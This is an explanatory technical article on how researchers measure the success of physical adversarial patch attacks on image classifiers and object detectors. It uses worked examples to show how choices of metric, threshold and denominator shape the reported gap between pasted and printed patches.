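# Measuring the success of physical adversarial attacks and the gap between digital and physical tests

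## What a physical attack test measures

A physical adversarial attack, or physical attack, is an object or surface altered so that a vision model makes errors on photographs of it. A common form is the patch, a bounded printed pattern on or near an object, such as a vinyl decal on a car roof or a panel on a T-shirt. Researchers have used such attacks against face recognition, road-sign recognition, pedestrian detection and the analysis of aerial images. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish physical attacks from digital ones by whether the attacker changes the scene before the camera forms an image or edits the pixels afterwards.

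The result of testing such an object is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of scored units in which the attack had its intended effect. The unit can be an image, a video frame or a complete drive past a sign, and a rate means little unless its unit is named. Many published rates are for pasted patches, which software inserts into an image file, rather than printed patches, which are mounted and photographed. According to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), most of the evidence for aerial images comes from pasted patches. The digital-to-physical gap is the difference in success rate between pasted and printed patches under matched conditions, and almost every step between the image file and the model's output can add to it.

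### From pixels to a decision

Shrestha and colleagues designed a roof decal to make models miss vehicles in aerial images. The decal begins as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells. An optimiser pastes the grid onto rendered aerial images, measures how strongly a model still responds to the vehicle, and adjusts the colours to weaken that response. At this stage, unless the designer takes precautions, the model receives exactly the colours that the optimiser chose.

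A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a digital attack can use. When one team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the average colourfulness dropped by about 46%. Subtle patterns suffer most. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that they could defeat a face recogniser by changing the pixels of a face image by 1.7 on average, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times as much. They therefore confined the attack to bold patterns on eyeglass frames. However, a smaller range of colours does not always weaken a patch. In simulation, a roof decal did better with the printer's real colours than with an idealised palette on three of six models that label images pixel by pixel.

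The attack must also be mounted on a real object. A car roof has a flat panel of limited size, so a decal that overhangs it can exist only in the image file. Cloth folds and stretches. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) filmed people walking in printed shirts and reported a drop of around 10% from digital to physical success. The position of a patch matters too. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) got their best digital result from strips laid around a car, but a patch on the roof held up better in print, which they attributed to its more consistent visibility.

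Lighting also changes a printed patch's colours. A patch optimised only digitally generally stops working once printed, which *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on models that control robots, attributes to the combined effects of printing, camera and lighting. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors, dim conditions shortened the detectors' reliable range by 2 to 5 metres even with no attack present, so a missed detection in dim light may not be caused by the adversarial pattern.

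Angle and distance determine how much of the pattern reaches the sensor. Seen from 70 degrees off the vertical, a flat roof decal appears about a third of its true length in one direction. Shrestha and colleagues designed their two-metre decal for a distance at which one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of roof. At that distance the decal is about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages roughly seven cells of the original grid in each direction, so finer detail is lost before the image reaches any model.

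The sensor adds noise, and the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that turns raw sensor readings into a picture, adjusts colour and contrast. Two cameras pointed at the same patch can therefore produce rather different images. Software then crops and resizes the picture to fit the model. The face recognisers that Sharif and colleagues attacked took images of 224 by 224 pixels. The eyeglass frames used in the attack filled about 6.5% of each image, or some 3,300 pixels, however detailed the original photograph was.

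The model produces its output only at this point, and the rest of the system usually processes that output further. A surveillance system, for instance, links detections across frames into tracks and raises alarms based on those tracks. It can tolerate a single detection error or turn it into an error that lasts for many frames.

Attack designers try to anticipate these losses, and two of their tools are common in the literature. The first, expectation over transformation (EOT), was introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). It optimises a pattern over many random changes, such as changes of angle, scale and brightness. The optimiser maximises the average of log P(y | t(x)) over transformations t drawn from a chosen set T, minus a penalty for visible change, where x is the altered object and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants.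 The pattern's robustness depends heavily on T, which, as the paper acknowledges, can only approximate real-world transformations. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists rotations of up to 15 degrees either way among the widely used settings, but success within that range doesn't show that an attack will work at 40 degrees.

The non-printability score, from Sharif and colleagues, measures how far a pattern's colours are from those a printer can reproduce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between that pixel's colour and every colour in a printable set, so the product is near zero if the pixel closely matches any one of them. The score is the sum of these products over all pixels. Sharif and colleagues built their set by printing a palette, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 colours. Shrestha and colleagues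 complain that published scores typically use a generic set instead of one made for the printer in use. A low score means only that the colours are printable, not that the printed pattern works.

### What the model returns

A classifier takes a whole image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. An attack on it succeeds if the most probable class is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the wrong class the attacker chose. A detector also locates objects, and returns a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each one. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) points out that a detector scores a great many candidate boxes across the image. A pattern meant to hide an object therefore has to lower the score of every candidate box that would cover it.

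Two thresholds turn this output into hits and misses. The confidence threshold discards boxes with low scores. The overlap threshold discards boxes in the wrong place, based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the typical overlap threshold. Suppose a stop sign fills a box 100 pixels square. If the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.67 and the prediction passes. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, they share 6,400 of 13,600 pixels, so the IoU is 0.47 and the sign counts as missed.

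For example, a detector might return four boxes across four images that each contain one such sign. As we go through the boxes one at a time, precision is the share of boxes checked so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four signs found.

| Confidence | IoU with the sign | Verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
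| 0.60 | 0.47 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here each newly found sign raises recall by 0.25, so AP is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision, the usual single score for a detector.

If a patch halves all four confidence scores, their order stays the same, so AP stays at 0.69. But AP describes a detector across all possible thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one. A product that ignores boxes below 0.50 would go from finding three signs to finding none.

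A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. The terms come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) uses "disappearance" and "creation" for much the same two attacks.

### The printed photographs of 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether altered images would still fool a model when seen through a camera, which was an open question in July 2016. They took pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered them to mislead a classifier called Inception v3, changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount (at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255). They printed clean and altered versions on the same sheets with an office printer, added QR codes in the corners, and photographed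 the sheets with a handheld phone. Software used the codes to straighten the photographs and cut out each picture for the classifier. When the software could not find a code, they discarded the photograph, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

They compared several ways of making the alteration. The "fast" method takes one coarse step. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps, and the "least-likely class" method takes many small steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the attack gain at the largest alteration, which is the error rate on altered images minus the error rate on clean ones. It is calculated from the published accuracies on 102 randomly chosen images per method. The last column gives the destruction rate, which is the share of images classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered that were classified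 correctly again after being printed and photographed.

| Method | Gain on image files | Gain on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 49 points | 43 points | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 53 points | 24 points | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 78 points | 11 points | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking. The method that caused 99% errors on digital files became the weakest, while the crude method lost little of its effect. Choosing the digital successes with the highest confidence did not help the finer methods. Among images that the least-likely-class method had made the classifier mislabel with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate rose to 87.5%. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that such confidence depends on subtle pixel patterns that a camera destroys. Their follow-up with simulated distortions fits this explanation. Changes in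 brightness and contrast did little harm to the attacks, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

The effect could therefore survive a camera, but the team had photographed flat sheets in ordinary indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. A year later, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier photographs were taken at short range, whereas a car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. Their own trials made them doubt that the effect would persist across those changes. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) added that detectors should be harder to fool than classifiers because they must locate the object and draw their own box around it, and they place the box imprecisely,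 so the pattern's position inside it varies.

The doubts soon proved wrong as a general claim. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2, but labelled an unaltered print a turtle every time. It also labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended target, in 59 photographs. Eykholt and colleagues attacked road signs with printed stickers, and by the end of 2018 *Seeing isn't Believing* had reported success rates of up to 92.4% against detectors, at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

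### Four questions

The two camps of 2017 were partly answering different questions about whether an attack works. One can ask whether the pattern ever works through a camera, under what conditions it works, which models it works on besides the one it was made for, and what consequences it has for the system around the model.

A few photographs can show that a physical attack can work, provided that the same model gets the unaltered object right in the same setting. Showing that an attack never works is much harder. Shrestha and colleagues stuck scaled-down prints of their decal on die-cast cars and recorded no successes, but they ran so few trials that the true success rate could still have been as high as 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result does not show that a gap exists between simulated and physical performance.

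The operational envelope of an attack is the set of viewing conditions under which it succeeds once fixed and deployed. A test maps only the part of the envelope it covers, and claims most often go beyond the evidence when they concern untested conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) concludes that its patches make people effectively invisible to detectors in real environments. It ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and the patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is rather close for a street camera. Attacks don't always weaken with distance. *AdvSerial* had a subject walk from 5 to 30 metres and counted a detection failure whenever the class was wrong or either confidence or IoU was 0.5 or less. Two of the five detectors performed fairly well at close range and worse further out.

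An attack is white-box when the attacker knows the internals of the victim model, the one under attack. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker doesn't know them, so makes the pattern on a surrogate model and hopes it also works on the victim. Whether it will is hard to predict. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their decal on SegFormer-B0 and, in simulation, it raised that model's failure rate by 13 percentage points over a control patch, an ordinary design of the same size. The rise was under 2 points on SegFormer-B2, a close relative, but 60 points on DeepLabv3, an unrelated model. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) calls transfer the most critical remaining hurdle because better rendering has largely closed the digital-to-physical gap. That may be true for camouflage that covers a whole vehicle, but the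 results for flat roof patches give less reason to think the gap is closed.

An attack can affect the whole system less or more than the model's error rate suggests. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, observe that suppressing a detection in one frame may matter little if the tracker recovers the person's identity over time. They also note that an attack that looks modest frame by frame can leave the wrong identity attached to someone for as long as the track lasts. Testers therefore need to measure system-level success separately, at the output that somebody acts on, such as the alarm, the track, or the stop sign on the driver's display.

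## Choosing a success measure for classifiers and detectors

A success measure should match the claim the tester wants to make. Showing that a patch hides a pedestrian requires a different measure from showing that a pattern survives printing. The measures below all score single images or frames, and a tester can often compute several from the same photographs, but they can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

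### Error rates and their denominators

For a classifier, the untargeted error rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y]. Here N is the number of attacked images, f(x′) is the class the model predicts for an attacked image x′, and y is the correct class. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The targeted rate replaces the condition with f(x′) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants. The 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle has a targeted rate of 82% and an untargeted rate of 98%.

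The untargeted rate fits a claim that the model is unreliable when shown the object. It counts harmless and dangerous confusions equally, and it includes ordinary mistakes that the model would have made without the attack. The targeted rate includes fewer ordinary mistakes because few of them match the attacker's chosen class, but it doesn't count attacks that ruin the output in some other way. Attack gain subtracts the ordinary mistakes, so it fits a claim that the altered object caused the failures.

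Detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers, so one number rarely covers them all. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports separate rates for real objects that no box covers, boxes that cover no real object, and boxes with the wrong class. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) counts an attack meant to turn one product into another as successful only if the original product disappears from the output and the target product appears.

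An attack's measured success rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 signs when they are clean and 30 when they carry a patch, and all 30 are among the original 60. The miss rate is 70% over all signs, but 50% over the 60 signs that the detector found when clean. The attack gain, meaning the rise in the miss rate over all signs, is 30 points. A paper could report any of these figures as its success rate. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) divides by all images. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) counts only objects that the model recognised correctly before the attack. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) counts objects that the detector reported on the clean image.

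When success is measured as the share of all patched objects that the detector misses, a weak detector inflates the rate, because objects it would have missed anyway count as successes. Counting only the objects that the detector finds without the patch fixes this but can leave very few of them. If the detector finds only 5 of 100 clean signs, and the patch hides 4 of those while the other 95 stay missed, the restricted rate is 80%, but the attack gain (the increase in the miss rate) is 4 percentage points. The restricted rate also leaves out any sign that the detector missed when clean and found when patched.

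With image files, software can score the same picture with and without the patch. Outdoors, the light, viewpoint and vehicle's position change between takes, so Woo and Lee compared averages over separate sets of frames. Testers can still compute attack gain this way because it requires only two failure rates. To compute the restricted rate, they need matched pairs, which usually means fixing the camera and object in place and swapping only the patch.

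The destruction rate needs matched versions too. Write C(X) = 1 if the model reads image X correctly and 0 if it does not, and let T stand for printing and photographing. The rate is then

Σ C(X) × (1 − C(X_adv)) × C(T(X_adv)) ÷ Σ C(X) × (1 − C(X_adv)).

The destruction rate is the share of an attack's digital successes that printing and photographing undid, so a high rate means the attack failed. It suits claims about how well digital successes survive this process. It leaves out how many digital successes there were, so an attack that fooled the model on only three files and survived printing on all three gets a perfect score of zero. It also doesn't account for whether the model could correctly classify a print of the original image.

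### Average precision and confidence

Researchers who attack detectors most often report the fall in average precision (AP) or in its mean over classes (mAP). Some subtract the score under attack from the clean score. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs attacks in a driving simulator, instead computes 1 − M_attack ÷ M_clean, where M is AP or another detection score, and calls the result an attack success rate. With this formula, a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 20% to 10% both give 50%.

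AP fits a claim that a patch degrades a detector across a dataset. It is a poor fit for a claim about hiding, as Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. A patch may break one pedestrian's box into several fragments, none of which overlaps the true box enough to count. Under AP, this counts as a missed person and several false alarms, although the detector has reported somebody in roughly the right place. A single box that has shrunk to the person's upper body also counts as a miss and a false alarm. Lian and colleagues prefer recall, since 1 minus recall is the share of real objects missed. Recall excludes the false alarms, but the shrunken box still counts as a miss.

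Clean mAP, the starting point for measuring an attack's effect, also varies between papers. Cao and colleagues and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* both treat the detector's own output on clean images as the ground truth, so clean mAP is 100% by definition. An mAP of 20% under attack is then a fall of 80 points, but it would be a fall of 36 points for the detector that Woo and Lee tested, which had a clean mAP of 56%.

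Even a large drop in mAP may not come from the adversarial pattern. In the same tests on edited images, a roof patch with a random pattern lowered mAP from 56% to 20%, and the optimised patch lowered it to 6%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns and not to covering the car, but their roof-patch results suggest the opposite, since the random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 percentage points.

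One study's main measure was the fall in objectness, the detector's score for whether a box contains any object. For pasted patches, it averaged (s − ŝ) ÷ s over all detected vehicles, where s is the score without the patch and ŝ the score with it. For printed patches, it divided the average score in frames with the patch by the average in frames without it. The two calculations can give different results for the same scores. Suppose two vehicles score 0.90 and 0.10 without a patch, and 0.45 and 0 with one. The first calculation averages falls of 50% and 100% to give 75%. The second divides an average of 0.225 by one of 0.50 to give 0.45, which is a fall of 55%.

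The roof patch cut objectness by 73% when pasted digitally into images and by 66% to 80% when printed and tested at one of the two outdoor locations. These figures come from different formulas, so they can't show whether printing made the patch less effective.

A fall in confidence can reveal an effect before it is strong enough to cause failures, but it doesn't show that anything failed. A score that drops from 0.95 to 0.55 has lost 42% of its value, yet a product with a threshold of 0.50 still reports the object. An average score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because every frame could have scored 0.5, or half could have scored 1 and half 0.

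The choice between objectness and mAP can reverse a finding. Woo and Lee optimised some patches with simulated rain, fog and snow and others without, and concluded that the weather effects did not help. The patches made without weather effects were stronger on objectness in all six comparisons, which covered three placements and two test conditions, but weaker on mAP in all six.

### Confidence and overlap thresholds

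The detector in the earlier worked example returned four boxes for four stop signs and had an AP of 0.69 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. One box failed only because its IoU was 0.47. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.45, at which that box would pass and AP would be 1.00. At 0.75, only one box would pass and AP would be 0.25. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the score depends heavily on how tightly the boxes fit. The "50" in "mAP50" normally refers to an overlap threshold of 0.5, but Lian and colleagues describe it as a confidence threshold.

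Confidence thresholds matter just as much for a miss rate. In the example, halving all four scores hides every sign at a confidence threshold of 0.50, for an attack gain of 75 points. At 0.30, the detector still finds two of the signs, and the gain is 25 points. Researchers often use their software's default threshold. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* uses 0.3 because it is the default in its detection toolbox, and *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes, uses 0.30 for much the same reason. A product is best tested at its own thresholds, and at a few values on either side to see how much the result depends on them.

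An appearing attack needs a different overlap rule because there is no real object to compare the box with. *APRICOT* counts a false detection if its IoU with the patch itself is at least 0.10. The threshold is low because patches often produce many small boxes, which a stricter rule would discard. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a study of defences, applied these thresholds and also required the detector to report the class the patch was designed to produce. The patches succeeded only 7.97% of the time against an undefended detector, so even a perfect defence could lower the success rate by less than 8 points. The proposed defence lowered it to 2.17%.

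Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure for hiding attacks, the practical attack success rate (PASR), which counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box. Their own patch, made and tested on the detector YOLOv3-tiny, did better than an earlier method called T-SEA on mAP (lowered to 3%, against 11% for T-SEA) and on the ordinary success rate (92% against 85%), but worse on PASR (75% against 80%).

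PASR also counts images instead of people, and an image counts as a success if any one person in it is hidden, so attacks succeed more easily on crowded images. A patch that hides each person independently with a probability of 0.3 succeeds on 30% of images with one person and 76% of images with four. This most likely explains why PASR is sometimes higher than the ordinary rate despite its stricter rule. For a T-SEA patch made on YOLOv3 and tested on bdd100k, a set of driving images, PASR was 64% and the ordinary rate 58%. In a physical test with one person in view, counting images is the same as counting people, so this problem doesn't arise. An overlap rule can't establish whether a car would brake for a box around someone's shoulders, because that depends on the car.

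### The stop-sign experiment of 2017

Lu and colleagues used the destruction rate to argue that physical attacks on detectors become less effective with distance. They cropped 100 photographs of stop signs, altered each with three attack methods aimed at the YOLO detector, and printed the clean and altered versions on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to simulate, at a smaller scale, a full-size sign a few metres from a car.

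| | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prints detected | 65% | 28% |
| Attacked prints detected | 29% | 27% |
| Attack gain | 36 points | 1 point |
| Destruction rate | 32% | 86% |

The destruction rates don't fit the paper's formula. Its denominator is the number of digital files that the detector detected when clean and missed when altered. YOLO detected only 11% of the clean cropped files and none of the altered ones, so the denominator would be 11, and no whole number out of 11 gives 32%. The rates do fit if the denominator is the number of clean prints that YOLO detected at the same distance. Then 21 out of 65 gives 32%, and 24 out of 28 gives 86%. The same reading reproduces the published rates for the other two attacks on the detector. If this reading is right, the 100 pairs of prints divide as follows.

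| Outcome for each pair | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Both prints detected | 21 | 24 |
| Only the clean print detected | 44 | 4 |
| Only the attacked print detected | 8 | 3 |
| Neither detected | 27 | 69 |

The printed attack clearly worked at half a metre, where YOLO missed 44 of the 65 signs it could otherwise detect. At a metre and a half, the attack made almost no difference to the total number of missed signs, which was about 72 in 100 with or without it. Both conclusions hold for this detector, these prints and these distances.

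The jump from 32% to 86% is much weaker evidence that distance destroys the pattern. Between the two distances, the number of signs on which an attack could show any effect fell from 65 to 28. YOLO could detect those 28 even when they were small, and they may also have been the hardest to hide. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same 28 signs at both distances, which the published percentages don't allow. The destruction rates alone also don't show that the detector had stopped detecting many of the clean signs.

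Another result from the same experiment goes against the general claim. Lu and colleagues made a second set of 30 altered signs using a road-sign classifier as the target and tested YOLO on the prints. With the fast method, YOLO detected 47% of the altered prints at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean prints. The attack gain therefore rose from 20 to 23 points with distance, while the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%. They suggest that these patterns were coarser and so easier to see from a distance. With so few signs, the 22% is probably 2 out of 9, so the figures show only that an attack does not have to weaken with distance.

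The team also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen, recording two frames per second. YOLO classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. The team attributed the two misclassifications to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. They argued that a rolling majority vote over recent frames could protect a car. Whether that works depends on where in the approach the misses occur, which an overall miss rate doesn't show.

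### One approach to a sign, scored several ways

Take an invented drive towards a stop sign, with 20 frames in each of five distance bins.

| Distance bin | Missed with patch | Missed without patch | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (farthest) | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 40 points |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 80 points |
| 3 | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 55 points |
| 4 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 40 points |
| 5 (nearest) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 points |
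| All frames | 60 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 43 points |

The same drive produces all of the following results.

| Measure | Result | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Frame ASR | 60% | How often the detector misses the patched sign on this approach |
| Attack gain | 43 points | How many of those misses the patch adds |
| Majority of bins (more than half the frames missed in at least three bins) | Success | The patch works at most of the distances tested |
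| Every bin (more than half the frames missed in all five) | Failure | The patch works at every distance tested |
| Longest run of missed frames | 40 to 52 frames | How long the sign stays undetected |

A paper that reported only the farthest bin could give a success rate of 100%, even though the detector also misses most clean signs at that distance. Most of the misses caused by the patch are in the second bin, where the detector finds the sign in 16 out of 20 frames without the patch.

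Frame ASR also depends on how many frames the camera takes at each distance. If the car slowed down and recorded 60 frames in the nearest bin instead of 20, again with no misses, frame ASR would fall from 60% to 43% and attack gain from 43 points to 31, even though the patch was the same. Averaging the five bin rates instead of pooling the frames would keep ASR at 60%.

The longest run of missed frames is a range here because the bins don't record the order of frames within them. The detector misses all 40 frames in the first two bins, and up to 12 more could follow directly. Without the patch, the longest possible run is 16. This measure fits claims about lost time better than any percentage, but one stray detection in the middle of a long gap cuts the run in two. It is also hard to interpret without the frame rate, because 40 frames last 20 seconds at two frames per second and just over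 one second at 30.

With a majority vote over all 100 frames, the system would report no sign. With a vote over only the last 20, it would detect the sign, but perhaps too late to stop. A product that stores earlier detections could do better or worse than either vote, so the final judgement needs a system-level measure. All 100 frames also come from one run, so a margin of error calculated as if they were independent trials would be invalid.

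### Measures in published work

Surveys have criticized inconsistent measures for several years. Wei, Tang and colleagues found two in common use, the attack success rate and the decline in accuracy, and the second means something different for each task. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 69 papers on physical attacks, called for a uniform physical test. The results they summarize use different measures, including a fall in recall for one clothing attack (24% indoors, 43% outdoors), a success rate for another (81%), an average fall in detector performance for a vehicle camouflage (26%), and a fall in objectness for a set of aerial patches (25% to 85%). *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) adds that studies also differ in their datasets and in whether they attack all classes or only one. Cao and colleagues surveyed nine earlier patch attacks and found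 that eight were evaluated with mAP and four with a success rate.

Newer papers still use no standard measure. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) compares earlier attacks in a table that lists a 93% targeted success rate for one printed patch, a fall in AP from 100% to 25.5% for another, and a 42.3% miss rate for a third. These figures cannot be used to rank the three because each is a different measure. The next table shows what seven papers from 2025 and 2026 measure, with one point about each that readers need to know before comparing its figures with those from other papers.

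| Paper | Measures | Point to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (2025) | mAP, ASR, PASR | ASR counts people and PASR counts images |
| *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) | mAP and mean recall over overlaps of 0.50 to 0.95, plus rates for hiding and altering | Adds a score for how natural the false boxes look |
| *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) | AP for people over overlaps of 0.5 to 0.95 | Each person has only a 50% chance of carrying the patch |
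| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) | mAP for pasted patches, ASR for printed ones | Gives no threshold for a physical success |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | mAP at an overlap of 0.45 | Compares control patches but gives no clean score |
| Woo and Lee (2026) | mAP and two measures of objectness | Uses different formulas for pasted and printed patches |
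| *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) | Success on the plain image | Logs results under simulated changes of view separately |

Six of the seven use some form of AP, which is better suited to comparing detectors on a fixed dataset than to supporting claims that a person or a car has disappeared. Details of the test can raise or lower the reported figure. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, about half the people in the test images carry no patch, so the overall fall in AP probably understates the effect on those who do. Zhu and colleagues define attack strength as the fall in mAP from clean to attacked images, but their main table gives no mAP for clean images, so readers can only measure the fall from a control patch. On one dataset, their patch left an average mAP of 28%, against 50% for a plain white patch and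 56% for random noise, so its advantage is 22 or 28 points depending on the control. They report consistently high success rates for the printed version and support them with photographs, but give no figures.

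## Comparing pasted patches with printed ones

To measure the digital-to-physical gap, a tester scores the same patch twice, once pasted into the image digitally and once printed and placed in the scene. The scene, the victim model, the success measure, and the patch's size and pose in the image all have to stay the same. Otherwise, the difference in scores will include more than the effect of using a physical patch.

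### A matched pair of tests

A tester can match the scene by pasting the pattern into photographs of the place where the print will hang. The tester fixes the camera and the object in place, photographs the object bare, mounts the print and photographs it, then removes the print and photographs the bare object again. Comparing the two sets of bare photographs shows whether the light changed between them. Software then finds the print's four corners and pastes the original pattern into the bare photographs at the same corners, so both versions have the same outline.

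Testers should also test a plain control patch both pasted and printed. Suppose a detector misses a bare object in 5% of photographs. A plain patch raises the miss rate to 10% when pasted and 15% when printed, and the adversarial patch raises it to 80% when pasted and 40% when printed. The adversarial patch's success rate is therefore 40 percentage points lower when printed. But its pattern adds 70 points over the plain patch when pasted and 25 when printed, so the effect of the pattern shrinks by 45 points. The 5% cancels out of the 40-point gap because the pasted and printed tests share the same bare photographs. If the tests use different scenes, the bare miss rates don't cancel, and the tester has to compare attack gains.

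It is easy to paste a patch at the wrong size when the corners are hard to find. Shrestha and colleagues could not locate the camera in their usual way because they had assembled their frame of printed markers incorrectly. Instead, they calculated the camera's distance from the toy car using d = fL ÷ p, where L is the car's known length, p is its length in the photograph in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Researchers can use the same formula to check the size of a pasted patch. If f is 1,000 pixels, a patch 30 centimetres wide and 3 metres away should be 100 pixels wide.

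### What pasting leaves out

Pasting usually puts a flat rectangle of exact colours onto a finished photograph. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) scaled their patches and rotated them by up to 20 degrees either way, but did not tilt them away from the camera, which is reasonable for a car roof seen from overhead. Pasted patches are inaccurate at oblique views, an error that *AdvScene* (2026) examines in reconstructed scenes.

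Light is harder to imitate. A shadow across a car darkens a printed patch, but software has to darken a pasted one. A glossy print can also reflect a lamp or the sky, and the camera may record a white spot instead of the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues included random changes in reflectance, gloss and lighting when they optimised their decal with EOT, but these variations don't show how light will affect a particular print.

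Printers also change the colours. When Shrestha and colleagues printed their chart of 216 colours, the median error was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference on which about 1 is barely visible. One colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Optimising a patch with the measured palette instead of an idealised one can avoid some of this error. It reduced the median distance between the patch's colours and the nearest printable colour from 8.0 to zero.

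A black-and-white laser printer cannot print grey, so it imitates grey with patterns of black dots. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read marks on ballots, found that printed and scanned ballot bubbles were darker and noisier than the original images, even after colour correction. Before the researchers added a noise-removing network, printing and scanning reduced the models' accuracy on unaltered bubbles from over 99% to under 90%.

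A pasted patch can also be sharper than the photograph around it, because the lens has blurred the scene but not the patch. A printed patch loses more fine detail as the camera moves farther away. If a patch has R cells along a side of s metres, and one image pixel covers g metres of the surface, each pixel spans Rg ÷ s cells in each direction. The roof decal has seven cells per pixel at its design distance and would have about fourteen at twice that distance. Software should average the cells when it shrinks the patch, as a camera roughly does. If it picks one cell per pixel instead, the pasted patch keeps contrast that a camera would not record.

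### The indoor experiments of 2024

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared pasted and printed patches in a small indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed the patches on ordinary paper and filmed the scene with a webcam, then repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second camera.

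They used two patches that earlier researchers had designed. The "global" patch is meant to suppress every correct detection from anywhere in the scene. They tested it on the detector YOLOv3 and scored it by mAP. The "local" patch has to overlap the object it hides. They tested it on YOLOv5 and scored it by the detector's confidence in that object. For both, a lower score means a stronger attack. They tested the local patch across these conditions only in print, so the comparison between pasted and printed patches uses only the global one.

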